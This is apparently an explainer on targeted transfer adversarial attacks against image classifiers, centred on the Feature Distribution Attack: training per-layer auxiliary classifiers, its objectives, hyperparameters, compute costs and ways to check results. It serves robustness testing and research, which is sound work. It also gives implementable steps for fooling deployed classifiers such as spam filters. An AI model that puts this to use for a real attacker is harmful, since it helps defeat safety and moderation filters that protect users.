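# Targeted transfer attacks that match a class's features layer by layer

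## Targeted transfer attacks and the case for using intermediate layers

A targeted transfer attack makes an image classifier return a particular wrong label even though the attacker cannot see inside it. The attacker uses their own network, the surrogate, to find a faint pattern of changes that pushes, say, a photograph of a goose towards the label "fire truck". They then submit the altered photograph to the classifier they want to fool, the black-box model. If it also returns "fire truck", the attack has transferred.

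Most targeted transfer attacks use only the surrogate's final output. A smaller group uses its intermediate layers. The attacker trains small classifiers that estimate, from one layer's output, whether an image belongs to the target class (the wrong label the attacker wants), and then alters the photograph to raise those estimates. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues developed this approach, called the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), in three papers. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (ICLR 2020) introduced it for single layers, and *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (NeurIPS 2020) extended it to several layers at once. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...* (ICCV workshop, 2021) tested it between networks that have no labels in common.

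### Layers, perturbations and the pixel budget

A neural network that classifies images processes them in layers. The first layer computes an array of numbers from the pixel values, the next computes another array from that one, and so on until the last layer produces one score (a logit) for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the label with the highest probability. The array that layer $l$ produces for an image $x$ is that layer's feature map, written $f_l(x)$. The original experiments mostly used convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

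An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a set of small changes to the pixel values of an image $x$, chosen so that the network mislabels $x + \delta$. Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could simply paste in a picture of a fire truck. The usual limit is a cap $\epsilon$ on how much each pixel value may change, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 16/255$, each red, green or blue value on the usual 0 to 255 scale may rise or fall by at most 16, about 6% of the range. The cap applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel in the picture by the full amount.

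*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference in which the organisers drew a cap of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps for each batch of images. The founding FDA papers used the top of that range, 16 steps, for targeted attacks, and this is still common practice. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses 16/255 throughout. This cap is fairly generous, and the ICLR team cut it to 4 and 8 steps when testing untargeted attacks, which are easier because any wrong label will do.

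### Who would run the test, and what the attacker knows

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In the white-box case, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In the black-box case, the attacker has neither the architecture nor the weights. Kurakin and colleagues further divide the black-box case by whether the attacker can send the model trial images and see its outputs. Query-based attacks can be powerful, but Inkawhich and colleagues point out in the workshop paper that they often need thousands of queries per image, so a provider can make them less practical by limiting the rate of requests. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation without querying the black-box model and sends it only the finished image.

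The natural user of a transfer test is a team about to deploy a classifier. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) presents adversarial attacks as a way to find a model's weaknesses before launch. Such a team has the weights and could run a white-box attack, but that attack succeeds nearly every time on an undefended network, so it doesn't show how much an outsider could do. A transfer test is meant to measure that. An external reviewer without the weights can also run one, as long as the owner lets them submit images. Kurakin and colleagues mention a spammer who uploads a doctored picture to get it past a social network's filter. The spammer needs a specific wrong answer ("harmless"), so if the filter recognizes a dozen kinds of spam, getting the picture classified as a different kind doesn't help.

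### Counting errors and hits

An untargeted attack succeeds when the label is wrong, a targeted one only when the label is the one the attacker picked. Papers on targeted transfer usually report both counts. Write $F$ for the label that the black-box model returns, $y_{src}$ for the correct label and $y_{tgt}$ for the target class:

- Error rate: the share of perturbed images with $F(x+\delta) \neq y_{src}$.
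- Targeted success rate: the share with $F(x+\delta) = y_{tgt}$.

The target is always a wrong label, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed the error rate. The difference between them is the share of images that the perturbation caused the model to misclassify as something other than the target.

In the ICLR and NeurIPS experiments, both rates cover only photographs that the surrogate and the black-box model classify correctly before the attack. Without this rule, if the black-box model already mistook a clean goose for a swan, the attack would be credited with an error it did not cause. The rule also excludes photographs that the surrogate already assigns to the target class, such as fire truck, because the attack would have nothing to change. An attack that does nothing therefore scores 0 on both rates, and a perfect one scores 1. Because the rates leave out photographs that either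 model misclassifies to begin with, they do not measure the error rate a service would see on everything its users upload.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a different denominator. It defines the "fooling rate" as the share of perturbed images fooling the surrogate that also fool the other model. Suppose an attack perturbs 1,000 images, fools the surrogate on 500 of them, and fools the black-box model on 200 of those 500 and on no others. Its fooling rate is 40%, while its error rate is 20%. The choice of denominator matters more for FDA than for most attacks, because plain FDA does not reliably push the surrogate to the target label, and the fooling rate excludes the images where it fails to do so. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which denominator each one uses.

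A successful transfer proves that, within the budget, there is an image on which this classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer, and that someone without its weights could find it. A low success rate proves much less, because another attack may do better. In the 2017 contest, for example, the winning defence classified 95.3% of adversarial images correctly when Kurakin and colleagues pooled all the attacks, but only 11.8% of those from the most effective attack against it.

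High transfer rates between benchmark networks can overstate how well an attack would work in practice. In most experiments, the surrogate and the black-box model were trained on the same photographs. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that this has probably made estimates of transfer too optimistic for real deployments, where the attacker may have no access to the training data. Several studies also feed the black-box model raw floating-point arrays, whereas an attacker has to upload a picture file, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as PNG or JPG before testing it. In their benchmark, most of the targeted attacks scored at or near zero against four of the five defences tried. The exception was the denoiser that won the 2017 defence track. All of these tests are digital, with the attacker setting the exact pixel values, so they do not show whether an attack would still work if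 the image were printed and photographed.

### TMIM, the standard attack on the output

The baseline in the FDA papers is the targeted momentum iterative method (TMIM), which uses only the surrogate's output. Dong and colleagues developed it, and their team won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest with it and its untargeted version.

The quantity it drives down is the cross-entropy $J(x, y_{tgt})$, which for a single target label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to that label. The loss is large when the surrogate sees no fire truck in the picture and approaches zero as it becomes certain of one. In the usual setting of $T = 10$ rounds the attack runs like this:

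1. Set the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, which is 1.6/255 here. Start from the clean photograph, $x_0 = x$, and an empty running total, $g_0 = 0$.
2. Feed the current image to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that no round counts for more merely because its gradient is large, and add it to the running total.
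4. Move every pixel value by one step against the sign of the total, then go back to the second step until all the rounds are done.

In symbols, with a decay factor $\mu$ that controls how much of the old total survives:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{tgt})}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{tgt})\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Ten steps of 1.6 add up to at most 16, so the image stays within the budget without further checks. Dong and colleagues set $\mu = 1$, which makes the total an unweighted sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

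That running total is the momentum, and its purpose is to improve transfer. Without it, an iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradient greedily and tends to exploit peculiarities of that network's decision regions. Dong and colleagues tested untargeted attacks made on Google's Inception v3 against its successor, Inception v4. The attack fooled Inception v3 on every image with or without momentum, but adding momentum raised its success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to transfer.

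Momentum did much less for targeted attacks. The winning team wrote in the contest report that they observed no transfer for targeted attacks, so they built their entry to attack several widely used networks directly. It won with a score of 0.40, compared with 0.78 for their untargeted entry.

The NeurIPS experiments put a number on the problem. Inkawhich and colleagues ran TMIM on ResNet-50 and passed the images to DenseNet-121, using 15,000 photographs with five random target classes each, 75,000 attacks in all. DenseNet-121 got 44.7% of the images wrong, but it returned the target class on only 3.0%. That is roughly 33,500 mistakes, of which some 2,250 were the mistake the attacker wanted, or one in fifteen. A wrong label picked blindly from the 999 available would match the target about once in a thousand mistakes, so some of the targeting does carry over. For an attacker who needs "fire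 truck" it is still a poor return. (Ten rounds is also a short run by current standards. Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300, and the 3.0% should not stand for everything an output-loss attack can do.)

Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar decision boundaries around a given image. Errors transfer much better than targets because a rough similarity is enough for an untargeted attack, which only has to move the image out of the correct label's region. A targeted attack has to move the image into one particular region out of a thousand, and TMIM relies on the surrogate to locate that region.

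### Aiming at a layer that other networks share

The founding papers keep the momentum and the budget but change what the attacker optimises. In the ICLR paper, Inkawhich and colleagues argue that networks trained for the same task on the same kind of photographs have to pick out much the same things in them. In their account, the earlier layers build up features that describe the data, while the last layers process those features in ways specific to each network. They therefore look for a layer in between, late enough for its features to capture what a fire truck is but early enough that those features are not yet specific to the surrogate. If the perturbed goose resembles a fire truck at that layer, another network with similar features may well classify it as a fire truck too.

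This was a hypothesis when they proposed it, and it does not specify what "resembles" means. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers copied the features of one hand-picked image of the target class. FDA instead models the features of the whole class. For a layer $l$ and a class $c$, a small auxiliary classifier takes the feature map $f_l(x)$ and estimates the probability that it comes from an image of class $c$, written $p(y = c \mid f_l(x))$. The attacker then perturbs the image to raise that probability for the target class. This calculation does not need the surrogate's output, although the later NeurIPS paper gives reasons to add it back.

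A 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives mixed evidence for attacking intermediate layers, although they conclude that manipulating intermediate representations consistently beats manipulating output scores for targeted transfer. Their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate support this conclusion for clean feature mixup, which blends the feature maps of other, unaltered images into those of the attacked image. It reached the target class 37.7% of the time on average over thirteen models (including the surrogate), compared with 14.8% for an attack that simply raises the target's output score. But feature space fine-tuning, which strengthens the target class's features in a middle layer and weakens those of the original class, averaged 13.3% and did worse than the output-score attack on all seven undefended black-box networks. Neither feature-level method trains a classifier for each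 layer, so the comparison doesn't test FDA directly. It does suggest that moving the attack to a middle layer is not enough by itself, and that a good deal depends on how the attacker measures resemblance to the target class in that layer.

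## Training a classifier for each layer and target class

FDA measures that resemblance with its small auxiliary classifiers. Before perturbing any image, the attacker trains one classifier for each combination of layer and target class they might use. The same classifiers can then be reused for every image.

### From a frozen surrogate to a set of classifiers

The ICLR and NeurIPS papers follow the same steps:

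1. Freeze the surrogate. Its weights stay fixed throughout, because the classifiers have to describe the features it already computes.
2. Pick the layers $l$ and the classes $c$.
3. Run labelled photographs through the surrogate as far as layer $l$ and collect the feature maps $f_l(x)$. A map is a positive example if the photograph shows class $c$ and a negative one if it shows anything else.
4. Train one binary classifier $g_{l,c}$ for each pair of layer and class. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log g$ on a positive example and $-\log(1-g)$ on a negative one.

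The number of classifiers is the number of layers times the number of classes. In the ICLR paper, Inkawhich and colleagues probed 14 layers of DenseNet-121, 14 of ResNet-50 and 10 of the older VGG-19. They thought covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at that many layers would take too much computation, so they drew ten at random, including goose and fire truck, and trained 380 classifiers. Once they knew which layer worked best, they trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at one layer each of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. The best attack from DenseNet-121 reached the target 34% of the time with ten classes and 29% to 31% with a thousand, so the ten-class pilot was a fair guide to the rest. An attacker who wants only one wrong label, like the spammer who needs "harmless", can train classifiers for that class alone.

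The third step needs labelled photographs, which both papers take from the surrogate's own training set, whereas TMIM needs only the finished network. One reviewer of the NeurIPS paper by Inkawhich and colleagues called the comparison with TMIM unfair for this reason, but broadly accepted the authors' reply. The requirement is a small burden on ImageNet, where researchers can get the photographs. A tester who has downloaded a specialised network without its data would first have to gather and label images of the target class and of many other things.

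### Fully connected and convolutional designs

In the ICLR design, each auxiliary classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units and a single output. The layers are fully connected, so every unit has its own weight for every number it receives. Towards the end of its third group of layers, ResNet-50 produces a feature map of 1,024 grids of 14 × 14 numbers, or 200,704 numbers per photograph. A classifier for this feature map needs 200,704 × 200 weights for the first hidden layer, 200 × 200 for the second and 200 for the output. With 401 bias terms, it has about 40.2 million parameters, compared with about 25.6 million in the whole of ResNet-50.

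The NeurIPS design replaces both hidden layers with convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the feature map, using the same weights at every position. The first convolution has 128 kernels, each covering 3 × 3 positions in all 1,024 grids. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks the grids from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7. Repeating these operations, again with 128 kernels, shrinks them to 3 × 3. A linear layer turns the remaining 1,152 numbers into one logit. During training, dropout zeroes 30% of those numbers at random, a standard precaution against memorising the examples.

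The first convolution takes 9 × 1,024 × 128 weights, the second 9 × 128 × 128 and the output 1,152. With 257 biases that makes about 1.33 million parameters, a thirtieth of the earlier design. The gap is wider still at an earlier layer, where ResNet-50 has fewer but larger grids:

| ResNet-50 feature map | Numbers per photograph | Fully connected classifier | Convolutional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
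| 1,024 × 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 40.2 million parameters | 1.33 million parameters |
| 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 80.3 million parameters | 0.74 million parameters |

Inkawhich and colleagues use the same convolutional design at every layer for simplicity, and they suggest that tailoring it to each layer might describe the features better. They recommend the convolutional design over the old one because it is more efficient, and they do not claim that it is more accurate. The transfer results don't show whether it is. Attacking the same single layer of ResNet-50, the ICLR version reached the target on DenseNet-121 in 24.3% of attempts and the NeurIPS version in 19.4%. But the step size and the weight on a second term in the objective also changed between the papers, so the drop may be unrelated to the classifiers.

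### The cost of five layers and a thousand classes

In the NeurIPS paper, each classifier trains for 8,000 iterations on batches of 64 feature maps. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls to 0.0001 after 6,000 iterations. Positives and negatives are sampled in equal numbers, so each classifier trains on about 256,000 of each. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so the fire truck classifier trains on each fire truck photograph roughly 200 times, while about four in five of the other photographs are never used. With so few distinct positives, the classifier could memorise them, so a tester should check each classifier on photographs it has not seen before building an attack on it.

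The largest attack in that paper uses five layers, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 5,000 classifiers. Together, they process 5,000 × 512,000 = 2.56 billion feature maps. If the surrogate were run separately for each classifier, it would have to do the equivalent of 2,000 passes over the ImageNet training set of 1.28 million photographs.

A single pass through the surrogate yields the feature maps of all five layers, so the five classifiers for one class can share their batches, which cuts the 2,000 passes to 400. Sharing batches between classes reduces the number further, because an image of a goose is a positive example for one classifier and a possible negative for the other 999. A tester who stores every feature map needs only one pass. Storing the maps for the whole training set takes about 7.2 terabytes at four bytes per number, since three of the five ResNet-50 layers produce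 the smaller map in the table and two produce the larger. The surrogate needs no backward pass during this training because its weights do not change.

The remaining work is training the classifiers, which takes 40 million iterations in all. Each classifier trains independently, so the tester can spread them across as many machines as are available. A second NeurIPS reviewer could not find in the paper how much time it takes to use several layers. As a rough illustration, at 100 iterations a second on one graphics processor, one classifier would take 80 seconds and all 5,000 would take between four and five days. With eight processors, the full set would take about 14 hours. The finished set has 5.5 billion parameters and takes up 22 gigabytes. The fully connected design would have needed 281 billion parameters and more than a terabyte.

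Inkawhich and colleagues say each classifier takes very little compute to train, which is right for one target class. Training five classifiers on shared batches takes 512,000 surrogate passes, less than half an epoch on ImageNet. Covering a thousand target classes multiplies that by a thousand. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) and *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which present rival attacks, both cite this as a drawback of FDA. Before training the final set, the attacker also has to find out which layers transfer best, and searching 14 candidate layers with ten classes takes 140 classifiers.

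### What the classifier learns

Each classifier estimates how likely it is that a given feature map came from a photograph of, say, a fire truck. The FDA papers describe these classifiers as models of feature distributions, which is only loosely true, because a model of the distribution would estimate how common that feature map is among photographs of fire trucks.

Write $z$ for a feature map, $p(z \mid c)$ for the density of such maps among photographs of the target class, and $p(z \mid \bar{c})$ for their density among photographs of all other classes together. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the training batches. Now take all the training examples with feature maps close to $z$, and suppose that a share $s$ of them are positives. If the classifier outputs $g$ for them, its average loss is $-s \log g - (1-s)\log(1-g)$, which is smallest when $g = s$. The ideal output is thus the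 share of positives among examples like this one, and by Bayes' rule that share is

$$g^*(z) = \frac{\pi\, p(z \mid c)}{\pi\, p(z \mid c) + (1-\pi)\, p(z \mid \bar{c})}.$$

Dividing $g^*$ by $1 - g^*$ and taking the logarithm gives the ideal logit:

$$\log \frac{g^*(z)}{1-g^*(z)} = \log \frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z \mid \bar{c})} + \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This identity is standard in statistics. *NAS-X* (2023), a paper on sequential Monte Carlo methods, derives it the same way and reports that a sufficiently flexible classifier approximates the true ratio well in practice. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) uses the balanced case to estimate ratios that cannot be calculated directly.

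With balanced batches, $\pi$ is one half, so the last term is zero and the logit is the log ratio of the two densities. With natural frequencies, where one photograph in 1,000 shows a fire truck, the last term is $\log(0.001/0.999)$, or about −6.9. If a feature map's density is 99 times as high among fire trucks as among everything else, a classifier trained on balanced batches should return 99% for it, and one trained on natural frequencies only 9%. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) removes this difference by subtracting the log of the prior ratio from the fitted logit, and a tester can do the same.

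The NeurIPS paper explicitly describes balancing, but the ICLR paper mentions only "unbiased batches", which could mean balanced batches or batches sampled at natural frequencies. Balancing shifts the score by the same amount for every image, so it does not change the direction in which the attack should move the pixels. When the attack uses only one classifier, the momentum method's normalisation also cancels the change in gradient size. The shift does matter if the attacker adds other terms to the objective or reads the score as a probability. Balancing also matters for training, because at natural frequencies only about one in 16 batches of 64 images would contain a fire truck.

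The ratio also depends on what the negatives are. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) studied a related tool that finds a direction in a hidden layer separating examples of a concept from other images. They found that the direction can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of those other images. Likewise, an auxiliary classifier trained to separate fire trucks from the 999 other ImageNet classes could differ a good deal from one trained to separate the same fire trucks from a dozen kinds of vehicle.

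### A high ratio far from any real fire truck

In the NeurIPS paper, Inkawhich and colleagues write that maximising the classifier's output puts the perturbed feature map in a high-probability region of the target class. The derivation does not support this, because a density ratio can also be large when its denominator is tiny. As *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out, one cannot recover the two densities from their ratio.

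A simple example shows how a classifier's score can rise as features become less typical of the target class. Suppose a feature map were a single number $z$, normally distributed around 1 for fire trucks and around −1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The log ratio of the two densities is then $2z$. At $z = 1$, where fire trucks are most common, a perfect balanced classifier returns 88%. At $z = 10$ it returns 99.9999998%, although fire trucks are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times rarer there than at their centre. The score is higher because it depends only on the ratio, and everything else is even rarer at that point. An attacker who keeps raising the score therefore moves past the typical fire trucks, limited only by the pixel budget.

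This may not hurt the attack, because the black-box model also picks its label by comparing classes, so an image can be labelled "fire truck" without having the features of any real fire truck. The ratio is also much easier to estimate than the density, which would require modelling 200,704 dimensions from about 1,300 photographs. But the intuition behind the method, that the altered goose image now has features like a fire truck's in the network's middle layers, needs separate evidence.

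The discussion so far has assumed a perfect classifier. A trained classifier has learned only from clean photographs, so it extrapolates when given feature maps unlike theirs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks almost always give confident answers far from their training data. Such a network is piecewise linear, and a path that runs far enough in one direction ends up in a single piece, where the logit can keep rising. The NeurIPS classifiers are of this type. However, the theorem doesn't carry over directly, because confidence cannot grow without limit when the inputs are bounded, as images are (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). A budget of 16 steps per pixel value also limits how far the features can move.

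The more immediate worry is that FDA is itself a white-box attack on a neural network. The attacker joins the surrogate's layers up to $l$ to the auxiliary classifier and follows the gradient of the combined network, much as TMIM follows the gradient of the surrogate's output. Such attacks rarely fail on an undefended network, and nothing in the training protects the auxiliary classifier. Reading hidden features does not make a classifier robust. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) attacked linear probes, which are simpler classifiers on hidden layers, and changed their results through subtle alterations to the example images of a concept. (That attack alters the examples behind the probe, whereas FDA alters the image that the classifier judges.)

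### How a tester would notice

The warning sign is a score near 100% at the surrogate's attacked layer together with a low targeted success rate on other networks. Inkawhich and colleagues saw something similar in the founding results. When they attacked one layer of ResNet-50, its intermediate feature maps scored nearly 100% for the target class, yet DenseNet-121 predicted that class in only 19.4% of cases. Scores were also higher in the surrogate than in the black-box model, even at layers they had not attacked.

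The symptom can mean either that the attack fooled the auxiliary classifier, or that the layer's features moved towards the target class but those in later layers did not. A tester can start to tell which by training a second classifier on the same layer from a different random start, preferably with a different design, and keeping it out of the attack. If the second classifier's score stays low, the attack has fooled the first one, but if it also rises, that is weaker evidence that the features moved, because perturbations often transfer between classifiers trained on the same data.

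The ICLR paper includes a stricter test that uses classifiers on another network's layers. Inkawhich and colleagues also trained auxiliary classifiers on the black-box models and measured how much the perturbation raised these classifiers' estimated probability of the target class. The average increase peaked at around 80 percentage points for images made on DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, and at around 40 for images made on VGG-19. The attack did not use the black-box classifiers, so FDA must do more than exploit quirks of the classifiers it was built on. But the black-box classifiers still estimate ratios and cannot show whether the perturbed features lie among those of real images.

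For that, the tester has to compare feature maps directly. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds the 75 training photographs whose features are closest to those of the attacked image at each layer, and counts their labels. The paper suggests that an adversarial image with many neighbours from the wrong class is more likely to transfer. This takes little computation if the tester has stored the feature maps. The tester should record the distances as well as the labels, because a feature map far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours, and they may all share a label.

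Three studies made comparisons of this kind, though none used FDA images, and their results differ somewhat. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances to real ImageNet photographs. For most adversarial images, the distance to the target class was smaller than the average distance between the original and target classes, but the study still concluded that their features were inconsistent with those of real images. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) used 1,000 adversarial images on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their activations were closer to the centre of the target class than those of images from other classes, but not as close as those of genuine members of the target class.

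*Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) found that adversarial images often kept more neighbours from their original class, even near the last hidden layer, when the attack limited the total size of the change. When the attack instead limited the change to each pixel, as FDA does, almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in two of the networks. This is the most encouraging of the three results for FDA, but the study counted only neighbours from the original and predicted classes, so it could not have detected an image that resembled neither.

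## Setting the objective and perturbing the image

Once the classifiers are ready, the attacker combines their outputs into a single number, the objective, and changes the pixels to raise it. All versions of FDA change the pixels with the same momentum method as TMIM, but they differ in what the objective includes.

### The terms of the objective

Plain FDA has one term, the probability that the auxiliary classifier at layer $l$ gives to the target class:

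$$\max_{\delta}\; p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$$

To make a model classify a photograph of a goose as a fire truck, the attacker alters the photograph to raise the fire truck classifier's output. The objective uses neither the surrogate's own prediction nor the goose label.

In the ICLR paper, Inkawhich and colleagues also tried two additions, both of which push the image away from its starting point. The first subtracts the probability of the source class:

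$$\max_{\delta}\; \lambda\, p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - (1-\lambda)\, p(y = y_{src} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.8, so the target class counts four times as much as the source class. This version needs a goose classifier as well as a fire truck classifier, and another for each additional kind of photograph the attacker wants to alter.

The second addition is the feature-distance term. Write $z$ for the original photograph's feature map at layer $l$ and $z'$ for the altered photograph's. The relative distance between the two is

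$$d_l = \frac{\|z' - z\|_2}{\|z\|_2},$$

and the attacker adds it to the objective with a weight $\eta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; p(y = y_{tgt} \mid z') + \eta\, d_l$$

The numerator is how far the perturbation has moved the feature map, and the denominator is the length of the original map. A value of 0.5 means the map has moved by half its original length. The term favours no particular direction and needs no extra classifier. It gave the best targeted results of the three versions, so the later papers build on it and call it "FDA". In the ICLR paper, "FDA" means the version without the distance, so figures labelled "FDA" in different papers may refer to different versions.

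Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, the NeurIPS paper, extended the objective to $N$ layers. Write $p_l$ for the target-class probability at layer $l$ of the altered image. Then FDA(N) is

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l} \left( p_l + \eta\, d_l \right)$$

The general formula allows a different weight for each layer, but they weighted all layers equally for simplicity. The last extension, "+xent", subtracts the surrogate's output cross-entropy $J$ with a weight $\gamma$:

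$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l} \left( p_l + \eta\, d_l \right) - \gamma\, J(x+\delta,\, y_{tgt})$$

They added the extra term because an image can score as a fire truck at a middle layer while the surrogate itself still predicts something else. The term makes the attack work on the surrogate's prediction too.

For untargeted attacks, the ICLR team tried three objectives: lowering the source-class probability, lowering it with the feature-distance term added, and maximising the feature distance alone. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the distance alone did slightly better than the other two, so moving the features in no particular direction is already a good way to cause errors.

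### One round of the attack

The optimiser minimises a loss, so the signs flip. The full loss for the altered image $x_k$ after $k$ rounds is

$$L(x_k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l} \left( -\log p_l - \eta\, d_l \right) + \gamma\, J(x_k,\, y_{tgt})$$

with $\log p_l$ in place of $p_l$, a change that matters once there is more than one term. For plain FDA on one layer, only $-\log p_l$ remains. A round then goes as follows:

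1. Run the current image through the surrogate as far as layer $l$ and stop there. With several layers, run it as far as the deepest one, and with the output loss, run it to the end.
2. Pass each feature map to the target class's auxiliary classifier for that layer, which returns $p_l$.
3. Compute the binary cross-entropy between $p_l$ and 1, which is $-\log p_l$, and add any other terms.
4. Follow the gradient of this loss back through the auxiliary classifier and the surrogate's layers to the pixels. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
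5. Update the running total and move every pixel value by one step $\alpha$, as in TMIM with a decay factor of 1. This includes dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values (its L1 norm).
6. Clip the result so that each pixel value stays within the budget and between 0 and 1.

All three founding papers run the attack for ten iterations. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same settings as the third, and in most of its tests it runs the attack on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 at the same time.

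| Setting | ICLR 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 | Workshop 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 1.6/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| Distance weight $\eta$, ResNet-50 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Distance weight $\eta$, DenseNet-121 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Output-loss weight $\gamma$ | no such term | $10^{-4}$ | no such term |

The step size determines what clipping is needed. The ICLR version's steps add up to exactly the budget, so it only has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The later versions take ten steps of 2, which could add up to 20 and exceed the budget of 16, so they must also clip the perturbation to the budget. A pixel value that moves in the same direction for the first eight steps reaches the limit, and in the last two it can only stay there or move back.

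If the original pixel values are whole numbers on the 0 to 255 scale, steps of 2 also keep every altered value a whole number, which a PNG file stores exactly. Steps of 1.6 can change a pixel value by 9.6 or 12.8, and saving the image then rounds the result. The rounding error is at most 0.4, which is probably too small to matter much.

Two implementation details can spoil a run without producing an error message. The auxiliary classifiers use dropout during training, which must be off during the attack, or the gradient will vary randomly between passes. Standard ImageNet networks also expect normalised inputs, with each colour channel's mean subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. Clipping must be done on the actual pixel values, before normalisation, or the perturbation budget will be wrong.

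### Log loss against raw probability

The objectives in all three papers use the raw probability $p$. But according to the ICLR paper, the attack minimises the binary cross-entropy, so it raises $\log p$. The two quantities increase together, but their gradients with respect to the image differ in size at a given value of $p$.

Let $s$ be the classifier's logit, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = p\,(1-p).$$

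In both cases, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the factor times the gradient of $s$. If the objective contains only one classifier, the factor is a single positive number, which the L1 normalisation removes. Plain FDA on one layer therefore produces the same image with either factor, apart from rounding errors.

With two layers, the factors determine each layer's relative influence. Suppose the fire truck classifier gives a probability of 0.02 at the first layer and 0.5 at the second, and that both logits respond equally strongly to the pixels. Under log loss the factors are 0.98 and 0.50, so the first layer has about twice the influence of the second. Under raw probability they are 0.02 and 0.25, so the first layer has about a thirteenth of the influence of the second. The attack would then mostly optimize the layer that already has the higher probability.

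Maximising the sum of the log probabilities is the same as maximising their product, while maximising the sum of the raw probabilities maximises their average. An image that scores 1 at one layer and 0 at another has the same average as one that scores 0.5 at both, but its product is 0 instead of 0.25. FDA(N) is meant to make the image resemble the target class at every chosen layer, which is an argument for log loss. The NeurIPS paper describes accumulating the losses over the layers, which also suggests log loss but does not confirm it.

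The version that subtracts the source class leaves a similar choice between the raw probability and a cross-entropy. At the start, the goose classifier might give the goose a probability of 0.99. Subtracting the raw probability gives a gradient of magnitude $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01, with respect to the goose logit. Using the binary cross-entropy between that probability and 0 gives a gradient of magnitude 0.99, a hundred times as large. The ICLR paper gives the raw formula and says only that the additional terms are trivial to incorporate, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

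Log loss has its own weakness, which is that the factor $1-p$ shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident. The output cross-entropy behaves in the same way. *S$^4$ST* (2024), a paper on a rival attack, derives its gradient with respect to $\phi$, the features just before the surrogate's last layer:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = (p_t - 1)\, w_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\, w_i$$

Here $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class, $p_i$ is its probability for another class $i$, and each $w$ is the last layer's weight vector for the corresponding class. As $p_t$ approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, every term in the sum vanishes. According to *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the gap between the target's logit and the other logits grows quickly under this loss and then levels off.

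*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists several attacks that replace or soften the cross-entropy for this reason. The simplest, the Logit attack, maximises the target's logit directly, which keeps the gradient for the target class consistent, according to *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024). Another, Po+Trip, uses a distance from hyperbolic geometry. According to *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks*, it can have the opposite problem, with gradients that become too large.

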